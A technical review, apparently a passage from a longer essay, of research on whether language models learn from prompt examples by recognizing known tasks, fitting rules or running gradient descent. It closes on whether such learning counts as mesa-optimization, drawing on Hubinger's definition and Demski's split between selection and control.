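A conventional learning program attaches no meaning to the names of the labels, so it should learn a reversed rule as easily as the ordinary one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that open models, including LLaMA and Falcon, usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even with the longest prompts tested. So the models used the labels in the prompt, but what they had learned in training still affected how well they used them.

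### Meaningless labels

A model can fail to follow reversed labels because it cannot learn from the examples, or because it still relies on the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative." Meaningless labels rule out the second cause. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but much better at 540 billion. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels but worse with reversed ones. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's ability to use the examples, but increased its reliance on the usual meanings even more.

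Frieda Rong had already described tests of this type on GPT-3 in a 2021 post about unnatural language for Stanford's AI laboratory. According to Wei and colleagues, Rong replaced ordinary labels with characters that were neither letters nor digits. Min and colleagues cite the post for the observation that models may rely more on correct labels in artificial tasks with limited inputs.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used meaningless labels to measure task learning separately from task recognition. They define task recognition as using the example inputs and the labels without using which input goes with which label:

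p(y | x_test, pairs) = p(y | x_test, inputs, labels)

One study compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and Meta's OPT models. The first kind had natural wording and correct labels. The second had the same wording but random labels, so the model could only recognize a task it already knew. The third didn't describe the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. The researchers found that even "0" has a negative association, so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt.

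With random labels, accuracy was well above chance but hardly rose with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With meaningless labels, large models improved steadily with more examples, while small models barely improved. After only 16 examples with meaningless labels, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate as it was with ordinary labels. Model size helped less with judging whether one sentence follows from another than with classifying sentiment, which is easier.

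This result for GPT-3 is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues, who group davinci with the small models that lost the most accuracy from meaningless labels. The two studies used different datasets and prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The result is easier to reconcile with GPT-3's failure on reversed labels, because labeling positive reviews "7" doesn't conflict with anything the model learned in training, as labeling them "negative" does.

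The experiment also requires less learning than its name suggests. A language model can already tell praise from criticism, so in a two-class sentiment task it has to work out that sentiment is the relevant distinction and then which symbol goes with which class. Once it has found the distinction, the assignment is a single bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that mapping the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from training could count as "an advanced form" of task recognition.

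In one test, Wei and colleagues gave models lists of numbers labeled according to a linear rule. When the lists were long, only sufficiently large models did better than chance. A model is unlikely to have stored the particular rule, so success here is better evidence of task learning than success with renamed sentiment classes. The model might still have learned during training how to fit linear rules.

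Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters. If their measures are right, the balance between recognizing tasks and learning them can change during training, so asking which one a model does is too simple.

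### How many training tasks it takes

In artificial problems, researchers can count the training tasks and calculate exactly what a model that only recognized those tasks would answer. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear functions with eight inputs and noisy labels. They drew M weight vectors before training and reused them throughout, with new inputs and noise each time. They then tested the transformers on functions with new weights.

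A Bayesian who knows that only these M functions exist averages their weight vectors according to how well each fits the examples. If the noise has variance σ², the estimate is:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

A Bayesian who instead assumes that the weights could be any draw from the normal distribution Raventós and colleagues used would make predictions using ridge regression with λ = σ². Ridge regression can fit functions that never appeared in training.

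For example, suppose the only training functions were y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which follow y = 2.5x. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiment, the first Bayesian assigns almost all probability to y = 3x and predicts 9 for the input 3. Ridge regression estimates a weight of 12.5/5.25, or about 2.38, and predicts 7.1. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to the correct answer, 7.5, but the first Bayesian would keep predicting 9.

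Networks trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the first Bayesian, who knew only the M training functions. They did as well as possible on those functions and badly on new ones. As M grew, the networks moved toward ridge regression, and they got close to it at a much smaller M than the first Bayesian did. Training on more data without adding functions made the networks more like the first Bayesian when M was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made them more like ridge regression, even though the first Bayesian would have had a lower training loss.

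The switch is therefore from estimating which stored function produced the examples to estimating the function itself. Raventós and colleagues also tested functions halfway between two training functions, where the two methods give clearly different answers. A network trained on 32 functions did poorly on these, but one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

A network trained on too many functions to store exactly might store only approximations, and so handle new functions by accident. Raventós and colleagues tested this by spreading the first Bayesian predictor's prior around each training function, by whatever amount worked best on new functions. The transformers still did better than this adjusted predictor. Each doubling of the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, only about doubled the threshold, even though the number of training functions needed to cover the possibilities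 grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The title calls this behavior non-Bayesian, but ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. The experiment therefore refutes only the narrow version of the Bayesian account in which a transformer's prior is limited to the tasks it was trained on.

### What changes inside the network

The threshold probably isn't a fixed property of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a lower one, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, for a smaller network, and making that network wider or deeper raised it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such switches as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts the training data and how complex it is. It treats training as a Bayesian choice between a memorizing predictor M and a generalizing predictor G. In rough form:

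log [P(M) / P(G)] = (M's accumulated advantage in loss) − (M's extra complexity)

With few tasks, memorizing them takes little storage and gives better predictions than generalizing. As the number of tasks grows, memorizing takes more storage and its predictive advantage shrinks. This advantage in loss builds up over training, so a network may generalize early on and memorize later. The formula describes which solution training favors, but not how a network carries out either one.

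In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of small two-layer transformers they had trained on sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain moves among ten states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. With three states, a sequence might be A B A B A C A B A. To predict what comes next, a network can count what followed A earlier in the sequence, which was B three times out of four, and give B a probability of 0.75. This method works for any chain. A network can also use the sequence to identify which of the K training chains produced it, then look up that chain's probability of moving from A to B. This second method needs a shorter sequence but fails on unfamiliar chains.

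Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. In the counting circuit, the first layer records which state came before each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. The memorizing circuit combines evidence from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, which later parts of the network use to retrieve the stored probabilities. Recognizing a task and learning one therefore used different circuits in these networks, although a simplified version of the memorizing circuit could also generalize under some designs.

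The network's behavior depends on where the number of training chains, K, falls relative to two thresholds. Below the first, K₁*, the network learns to memorize the chains before the counting circuit can form. Above K₁*, the counting circuit appears abruptly. If K is between K₁* and the second threshold, K₂*, the network later drifts back to memorizing, and the time it spends generalizing grows roughly as 1/(K₂* − K)². Above K₂*, it keeps generalizing, apparently because it can no longer reliably store and retrieve the individual chains.

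The regression threshold looks more like K₂*. Below it, the networks of Raventós and colleagues often approached ridge regression at first and then moved away from it. Among small networks, the threshold also rose with network size. If the resemblance holds, a network with more capacity needs more varied training before it settles on a general method. That complicates any argument from GPT-3's size alone, because a larger network can learn more complicated procedures but can also memorize more tasks.

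The counting circuit also shows that a network can learn an unfamiliar task without anything that resembles optimization. It can predict a chain that was absent from its training data by looking up what happened before. It doesn't propose and score candidate chains or improve an estimate step by step.

A general method can still adapt badly when a prompt contains more than one task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks predicted the quadratic function, and further quadratic examples helped less and less. The networks had never been trained on prompts that switched functions, so a Bayesian method that assumed a single function would have had trouble too, as would a program that fitted all the examples equally. These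 errors are therefore poor evidence for either reading.

### GPT-3 and later models

The evidence supports substantial task recognition and limited task learning in the original GPT-3. The model kept most of its accuracy with random labels on the datasets Min and colleagues tested, and it learned to attach arbitrary symbols to familiar classes in Pan and colleagues' test. It did not adopt reversed labels. None of these experiments shows that it learned a distinction it could not already make, which the strongest claims about few-shot learning require.

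The evidence for task learning is stronger for PaLM's largest version and OpenAI's later models, which followed reversed labels and handled meaningless ones better. These models date from 2022, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can learn from a prompt. The results on regression and Markov chains show that training on prediction can produce a general method if the tasks are varied enough. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so we cannot say whether those in GPT-3's training data were varied enough.

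The larger models could still be selecting and recombining distinctions they learned in training, or they could have a general procedure for fitting rules to examples. We can partly test this with a rule close to a famous one. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so 100 becomes 212. If the examples in a prompt instead follow y = 1.7x + 30, the right answer for 100 is 200. As the number of examples grows, a model that fits a line should approach 200, while a model that selects the nearest familiar rule should keep answering about 212.

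Success on this test would not show whether the model had learned a general procedure or only how to fit lines. To find out, researchers would need to train language models of the same size on equal amounts of text, control how many different rules the text contained, and leave out whole families of rules. They could then test the models on the missing families and check, as Gibson and colleagues did, whether the same circuit handled familiar and unfamiliar rules.

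## Whether language models trained on text learn by gradient descent

The regression experiments showed that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in its activations, and that training on solved regression problems can produce a transformer that does. Neither result shows how a model trained on text, like GPT-3, uses the examples in its prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that earlier work blurred this difference. One suitable set of weights for one kind of task is enough to show that transformers can run gradient descent, but to show that language models do run it, researchers have to examine the weights that training on text produces. Shen and colleagues state the claim about language models for every pretrained model and every well-defined task, and they concede that this may be too strong. A claim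 about some models and some tasks would still be interesting.

Claims that transformers learn by gradient descent also differ in what the descent is supposed to change. In the regression work of 2022, the layers fitted a small linear model that existed only in the activations. A bolder claim is that a prompt has the same effect on a language model as fine-tuning on the same examples. The gradient for a linear model is a short sum, but the gradient for a whole transformer involves all of its weights and normally requires a separate backward pass from the output to the first layer. Evidence that a network fits a linear model to its prompt is therefore not evidence that it fine-tunes itself.

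### Attention as a "meta-gradient"

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) defended the bolder idea that language models trained on text learn by gradient descent. They began with the same identity as the regression work: training a layer by gradient descent from starting weights W₀ adds a linear attention sum to the layer's output, and the values in that sum are the errors on past examples.

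Dai and colleagues ran this argument in reverse. They removed the softmax and a scaling factor from GPT's attention, and separated the contribution of the question's own tokens from that of the example tokens:

output ≈ W_zero q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (W_zero + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

W_zero describes what the layer would do with no examples in the prompt, and the sum looks like an update to W_zero. Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

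The algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention layer by definition, including a layer in an untrained network, a layer given a nonsense prompt, and a layer that makes the answer worse. The sum is a step of gradient descent on the task only if each vᵢ measures how wrong the current answer is on example i, and the algebra doesn't show that it does.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2.5, and an example has input 2 and label 5. The layer already gets this example right, so a gradient step on the squared error would change nothing. But an attention layer with key 2 and value 5 would add 5 × 2 = 10 to the multiplier, and under Dai and colleagues' definition the 5 would still be a meta-gradient. In the construction that von Oswald's team published the same month, the value matrix instead computes W₀x − y, which is zero for an example that the starting model already fits.

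We can always describe the update vkᵀ as a gradient step on some loss, such as −v · (Wk), whose gradient with respect to W is −vkᵀ. But this loss has no minimum, since a larger output in the direction of v always lowers it, and it may have nothing to do with the task. Calling an update a gradient step is therefore informative only if we can say which error it reduces.

### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

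Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with real fine-tuning, on two open GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. This went further than the regression work because the models had learned from text and the tasks were ordinary. Four of the six datasets were about opinions and sentiment, one was about news topics, and one was about whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples.

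They restricted the fine-tuning heavily to make it comparable to in-context learning. It changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it took one step per example, in the order and format of the prompt. They then listed four similarities between the two procedures: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, take them in the same order, and act on attention. The first repeats the rewriting, and the other three mostly follow from how they had set up the fine-tuning, so the list is weaker evidence than the measurements.

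| What they compared | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Changes in attention output (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention within the question (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Attention to the examples (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0 for random weights |

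Much of the overlap in corrected answers is to be expected, because prompting got most answers right anyway. On the film-review dataset SST2, the smaller model, when prompted, correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Prompting therefore did no better on the corrected questions than on the rest. On some other datasets, the overlap was well above the overall accuracy, so there is some shared pattern to explain.

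A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. Two random changes in a space with so many dimensions would almost never be that similar. But random changes are a weak comparison because they don't help with the task. Prompting and fine-tuning both push the model toward the right answers, and any two methods that do so might move the activations in somewhat similar directions.

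The accuracies count against the claim. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. Some of this gap arises because Dai and colleagues chose the set of examples that worked best for prompting, but they also tried dozens of step sizes for the fine-tuning. If prompting worked by doing this kind of fine-tuning internally, it is hard to see why it should be so much more accurate than the fine-tuning itself.

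Dai and colleagues also drew evidence from momentum, a common technique in which an optimizer adds a running average of past gradients to each step. If attention values are gradients, a running average of values might help in the same way. They trained two models with 350 million parameters, one of them with this addition, and its average few-shot accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 51.9% for the other. However, a running average that favors recent tokens also gives nearby text more influence, which they say was already known to help language models. The improvement would therefore not be surprising even if the values were unrelated to gradients.

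### What an untrained network scores

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

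To see how, let z be the output without examples, and let r and r′ be two random changes, at right angles to z and to each other, with squared length three times that of z. The outputs z + r and z + r′ then each have twice the length of z. After scaling, the two apparent changes point in the directions r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so they are no longer unrelated:

cosine = (r − z) · (r′ − z) / (‖r − z‖ ‖r′ − z‖) = ‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ × 2‖z‖) = 1/4

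So pure noise can score 0.25, more than either model's average in the table. The example doesn't show that real prompts and fine-tuning produce changes of this size, but when Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the same comparison on a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must have a cause other than a learned optimizer. On five datasets, the untrained network's attention outputs scored between 0.04 and 0.18 and the trained network's between 0.04 and 0.17, with almost identical averages. A network that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere scored slightly higher than both.

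This removes most of the support that the attention outputs gave to Dai and colleagues' claim. The evidence from the attention weights is less clear. Dai and colleagues had compared the weights directly, but these resemble each other partly because both procedures start from the same model. Deutch and colleagues therefore compared the changes in the weights. On this corrected measure, the trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, and the trained network scored higher on three of the five datasets. So Deutch and colleagues' statement that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones holds for the outputs but not, on average, for the attention weights.

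### The order in which layers receive information

Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to doubt that a forward pass could imitate fine-tuning at all. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the correction to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the backward pass carries the error from the output back through those layers.

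This is a good objection to the idea that each layer applies its own fine-tuning update as it processes the prompt, but it doesn't rule out every kind of internal training. Deutch and colleagues cite a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues in which a transformer's forward pass simulates the backward pass of a smaller transformer, though they know of no evidence that real models do this. The objection also doesn't apply to fitting a linear model, because each layer can compute that model's error from its input.

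They tried to repair the hypothesis with a version of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It treats each layer's output as if it were the last, converts it into a prediction of the next token, and adjusts that layer alone to improve the prediction:

loss = Σ over layers ℓ of cross-entropy(U(hₗ), next token)

Here hₗ is the output of layer ℓ's attention, U is the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities, and no correction passes between layers. These updates resembled the effects of prompting more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with average similarity rising from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights.

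Those scores are still low. Deutch and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They warn that the improvement may have an uninteresting cause, such as their method's larger updates, and that they tested only one model, mostly on sentiment tasks. Layer-by-layer training is a more plausible account of in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that a language model does it.

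### Does the order of the examples matter?

Shen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Their main argument starts from the premise that if a learning algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, rearranging the examples must have the same effect on both. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Rearranging the examples in a prompt often changes the model's answer, so in-context learning cannot be equivalent to standard gradient descent.

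To measure the effect, they took eight examples from a news-classification dataset and arranged them in ten random orders. They calculated how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the ten orders, then added up the results. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning. This remained true when fine-tuning used smaller batches or the Adam optimizer, and when they replaced LLaMA with GPT-J or Qwen-7B.

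The argument is decisive against gradient descent on the average error of all the examples, provided the claim is exact equivalence. It doesn't touch versions that take the examples one at a time. Suppose that a model starts with w = 0 and learns from the conflicting examples (1, 2) and (1, 4), with a step size of 0.5:

| Procedure | After the first step | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples together | 1.5 | 1.5 |
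| (1, 2), then (1, 4) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 4), then (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Deutch and colleagues made this reply and pointed out that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned one example at a time. Shen and colleagues did include such methods in their comparison, but they trained for up to 200 passes over the examples and first measured the effect of order after 20. Repeated passes reduce the influence of the original order, and they observed that sensitivity to order fell as training went on. A model reads the examples in a prompt only once, so a single training pass would be a fairer comparison.

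Even a network that averages over all the examples in every layer could be sensitive to their order. In GPT-style models, the processing of the second example can draw on the first, but not the reverse, so after several layers the examples have been processed differently. Sensitivity to order also counts against any exact method that treats examples alike, including the ideal Bayesian predictor for independent examples, so it is better evidence that language models learn imperfectly than of how they learn.

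### Weights and outputs in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those in the 2022 construction. If LLaMA's layers had that form, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, along with about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

This is weak evidence, because many different matrices compute the same function. If we rotate every activation vector in the same way and rotate the weights to match, the layer gives the same results, but hardly any entry in its matrices is zero. The construction is one convenient way to write the weights, and nothing in training favors it. Shen and colleagues' objection about the step size is fairer. The construction multiplies by η/N, where N is the number of examples, but the number of examples in a language model's prompt isn't fixed in advance. However,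 softmax attention takes an average rather than a sum, so it scales roughly correctly for any number of examples.

Their comparison of outputs is more informative. On four classification datasets, they gave LLaMA one, two, four or eight examples, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes of fine-tuning. They compared accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two procedures shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders produced outputs much more similar to each other than to those of a fine-tuned model.

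Fine-tuning on eight examples usually did worse than prompting. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognizes the task and relies on what it learned about that task in pretraining, which fits the evidence from experiments with random labels. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting stayed about the same in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, though this range is too narrow to conclude much about GPT-3, let alone current models.

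They also tried to test the more modest hypothesis that gradient descent changes only a small model inside the large one. Since nobody knows where such a model would be, they fine-tuned the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle of the network or near the end. This didn't match prompting either. But the linear model in the regression work is not one of the transformer's weight matrices, and its loss is the error on the examples, not LLaMA's next-token prediction error. Fine-tuning a value matrix is a different operation, so we can learn little from the mismatch about whether LLaMA fits temporary models.

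These results make it very unlikely that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. They barely test the smaller claim about temporary models. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

### Training on sequences instead of solved problems

The regression networks differ from GPT-3 partly in their training, since they were trained on prompts made of solved examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came a step closer to language modeling in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, where they trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence.

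Each item in their simplest sequences was a list of numbers, and each list was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. They drew a new matrix at random for every sequence. To predict well, a network has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, and every pair of neighboring items serves as a solved example. The natural error to reduce is:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

Here sₜ is the item at step t, Φ is the network's estimate of the matrix, and the sum runs over the pairs seen so far.

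When the researchers supplied each item together with the one before it, a single layer of linear attention again learned almost exactly one step of gradient descent. When they gave full transformers one item at a time, the first layer learned to join neighboring items. A linear probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's activations at step 50.

Later layers seemed to improve a fitted model gradually. With each layer, the next item became easier to read from the activations, as did the current item multiplied by the kind of inverse matrix that appears in the ridge regression formula. Multiplying the inputs by such a matrix lets a single gradient step reach the least-squares answer. The error of a 7-layer transformer fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm that combines this multiplication with gradient descent. The researchers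 had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network.

The standard softmax was less of an obstacle than expected. When the researchers replaced one softmax layer with a linear layer trained to copy it, the network's error hardly changed, as long as each item was a long enough list of numbers. The exception was the first layer, which needs the softmax to join neighboring items.

The most suggestive result came when the researchers took networks trained on sequences and gave them regression problems in the style of a few-shot prompt, with alternating inputs and labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The networks improved with more examples, although they had never been trained on such prompts. But because they had learned to join every neighboring pair, they also treated x₂ as the label of y₁, so n examples came with n − 1 false ones. This made the error rise before it fell. Language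 models sometimes do worse with one example than with none, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA, and false pairings are one possible cause. Training a separator token to go between the examples reduced the problem.

These networks were not trained to learn from solved examples, which answers one of Shen and colleagues' objections. But the hidden matrix was new in every sequence, so memorizing could not work, and the best predictor for this data is a form of least squares. Neither condition is guaranteed for text. Its tokens are words rather than lists of numbers, and much of what makes it predictable is the same from one document to the next. The researchers say more work is needed to determine whether the result holds outside their controlled setting.

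### When the gradient step fails to appear

Even on artificial sequences, a trained model does not necessarily learn plain gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed mathematically what a single layer of linear attention learns from sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. In their version, W multiplies each entry of xₜ by its own factor. The factors are complex numbers of size 1, so an entry's size stays the same throughout a sequence.

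They proved that training converges to one step of gradient descent if the entries of the first item are independent random numbers with mean zero and the initial weights have a suitable form. But when the entries come from a normal distribution, this step's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence is.

The cause is the fixed step size. If an entry has size m, the step that recovers its factor exactly is 1/m². The layer must use one step size for all sequences, and because large entries dominate the squared error, training produces a small one, 1/(5σ²), where σ² is the variance of the entries. The prediction is then m²/(5σ²) times the true value. Because m² averages σ², this ratio averages one fifth. The step is exact only in special cases, such as when the first item has a single nonzero entry of known size.

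When every sequence starts from a list of ones, the layer learns a plain gradient step only if the researchers block some of the weights from changing. Otherwise, their simulations suggest that it learns preconditioned gradient descent. So for the simplest possible layer, whether next-token prediction produces plain gradient descent depends on how the sequences begin. These cases are a weak basis for inferring what training on web text produces in a network with 96 layers.

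### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers who looked inside language models found other mechanisms. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the current word is "Marie," the head raises the probability of "Curie." This takes two layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the second searches for a token whose record matches the current token. The circuit that counts transitions in small networks trained on Markov chains works in much the same way.

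Von Oswald and colleagues report that in 2022 Olsson and colleagues found a strong correlation in models trained on text: in-context learning improved when this mechanism appeared during training. The first step is the same joining of neighbors that precedes gradient descent in the sequence networks, so finding it in a language model supports either account. The difference lies in what follows. An induction head predicts:

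Σ sₜ₊₁ softmax(β sₜ · s), where s is the current item

With a large β, nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and the head copies whatever came after it. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the question 3, the head answers 4, the label of the best match, whereas a gradient step of the right size gives 6. Copying also works poorly on long lists of numbers because close matches become rare, so von Oswald and colleagues think their sequence networks do something else. Copying works much better in text, where the same names and phrases recur.

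According to Deutch and colleagues, work by Todd and colleagues and by Hendel and colleagues in 2023 suggests that a model compresses the examples in its prompt into a single vector, called a function vector, which then steers it to perform the task. This fits task recognition well, since the vector could act as a label for a task the model has already learned. But it doesn't exclude gradient descent, because the weights of a fitted linear model are also a list of numbers that summarizes the examples. Finding a function vector shows where the result is, but not how the network computed it.

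In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads by disabling each kind in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The simple copying done by induction heads therefore seems to explain few-shot learning in large models poorly, though it may help models learn a better mechanism during training. If few-shot learning does use a learning algorithm, the function-vector heads would have to implement it, but it is still unclear what they compute.

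### Weight changes that exist only on paper

The idea of hidden weight updates returned in 2025 in a more exact form. In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues consider a block in which an attention layer feeds into an ordinary layer with weights W. Let a be the attention output for the question alone, and a′ the output when the examples come first. Then the block behaves as if the prompt had changed W:

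Wa′ = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, if W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, then ΔW = 4, and both sides equal 6. Unlike Dai and colleagues' rewriting, this one is exact for softmax attention. Activations can therefore stand in for weight changes in a precise sense, which answers the objection that a model with fixed weights cannot behave like one with different weights.

The equation is not evidence of a learning algorithm, though, for much the same reason as before. It holds for any prompt and any network weights, provided a is not zero. The update ΔW also depends on the question, because a does. Fine-tuning produces one new set of weights that is used for every question, while here each question needs its own ΔW. If a model had learned a rule from its examples, we would expect something to stay the same when only the question changes, and we can't tell from the equation whether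 anything does.

Dherin and colleagues also describe how ΔW changes as the prompt grows, and write each change as a gradient step on a loss that differs from token to token. Any sequence of changes can be written this way if the loss can change at each step. To show that the changes implement a learning algorithm, one would have to show that they reduce a single fixed error, such as the error on the examples.

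### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would change one label in the prompt and predict what happens to the answer. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), raise the second label from 4 to 5, and compare the answers before and after. The candidate mechanisms then predict different changes:

| Mechanism | Change for the question 3 | Change for the question −3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step with η = 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
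| Least squares | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Copying the label of the best match | +1 | 0 |
| Recognizing y = 2x and treating the 5 as a slip | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent would give changes of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05 after one, two and three steps, approaching the least-squares result. Outputs alone cannot show which algorithm a network runs, so researchers would have to look for this progression across the layers of a language model trained on ordinary text. They could start with the probes that von Oswald and colleagues used on their sequence networks.

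Researchers would then need to intervene on the network's activations. If the network runs gradient descent, its activations should contain, for each example, the difference between the label and the current prediction, and this difference should shrink as the fit improves. Altering the difference for one example should change the answer in proportion to that example's similarity to the question. A step size estimated from some questions should predict the effect of such changes on other questions. Researchers would also need to check that an untrained network fails the same test, to guard against the problem that Deutch and colleagues found.

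These interventions are easiest to do on number problems, but those are also where gradient descent is most likely to turn up. The interventions would also have to work on tasks like classifying the sentiment of film reviews with meaningless labels, where researchers would first have to find out how the model represents its inputs. If they worked only on number problems, the model would be using gradient descent to fit lines and some other method for most few-shot tasks.

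## Whether learning in context is a kind of search

Researchers who agree on exactly what a network computes when it fits a line to the examples in its prompt can still disagree on whether it is a mesa-optimizer, because they mean different things by "search". Evan Hubinger, who helped write the term's 2019 definition, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define.

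### Three ways to fit the same line

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with the question 3. A network has to find the multiplier w in y = wx, and the loss used earlier, which is half the average squared error, is L(w) = (5/4)(w − 2)². It could proceed in at least three ways:

| Method | What the network computes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidates | L is 5, 1.25, 0 and 1.25 for w = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it picks 2 | 6 |
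| Three gradient steps | errors on the two labels of 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 0.5 and 1 | 5.25 |
| Solving directly | w = 10/5 = 2 | 6 |

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search through options and score them on an explicitly represented objective. Trying candidates meets this requirement, but solving directly does not, because the network produces only one option. Gradient descent is harder to classify, because it moves through the multipliers 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 without computing L for any of them. It computes only how far off each label is, and a fixed formula turns those errors into the next multiplier.

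Hubinger and colleagues gave gradient descent as an example of an optimizer, so a transformer that takes several gradient steps should also count if its objective is explicit. Von Oswald and colleagues could read the gradient step off the weight matrices of their single-layer network, which makes its objective about as explicit as a neural network's can be. But one step from a fixed starting point is a very short search. Deeper networks take more steps, but their objective is harder to find in the weights. Fu and colleagues showed that some of them also improve too quickly to be using plain gradient descent. The closer a network comes to solving the equations directly, the less its method resembles search.

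### Selection and control

Abram Demski responded to the 2019 definition with the post *Selection vs Control*, which divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Trying one option doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every decision along the way counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot go back and fly a different route. The 2019 definition includes selection but excludes control, a choice Demski did not think was obviously right.

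A guided missile is a controller that can be very effective without searching. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula. A chess program is also a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching a tree of possible moves. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make a powerful controller.

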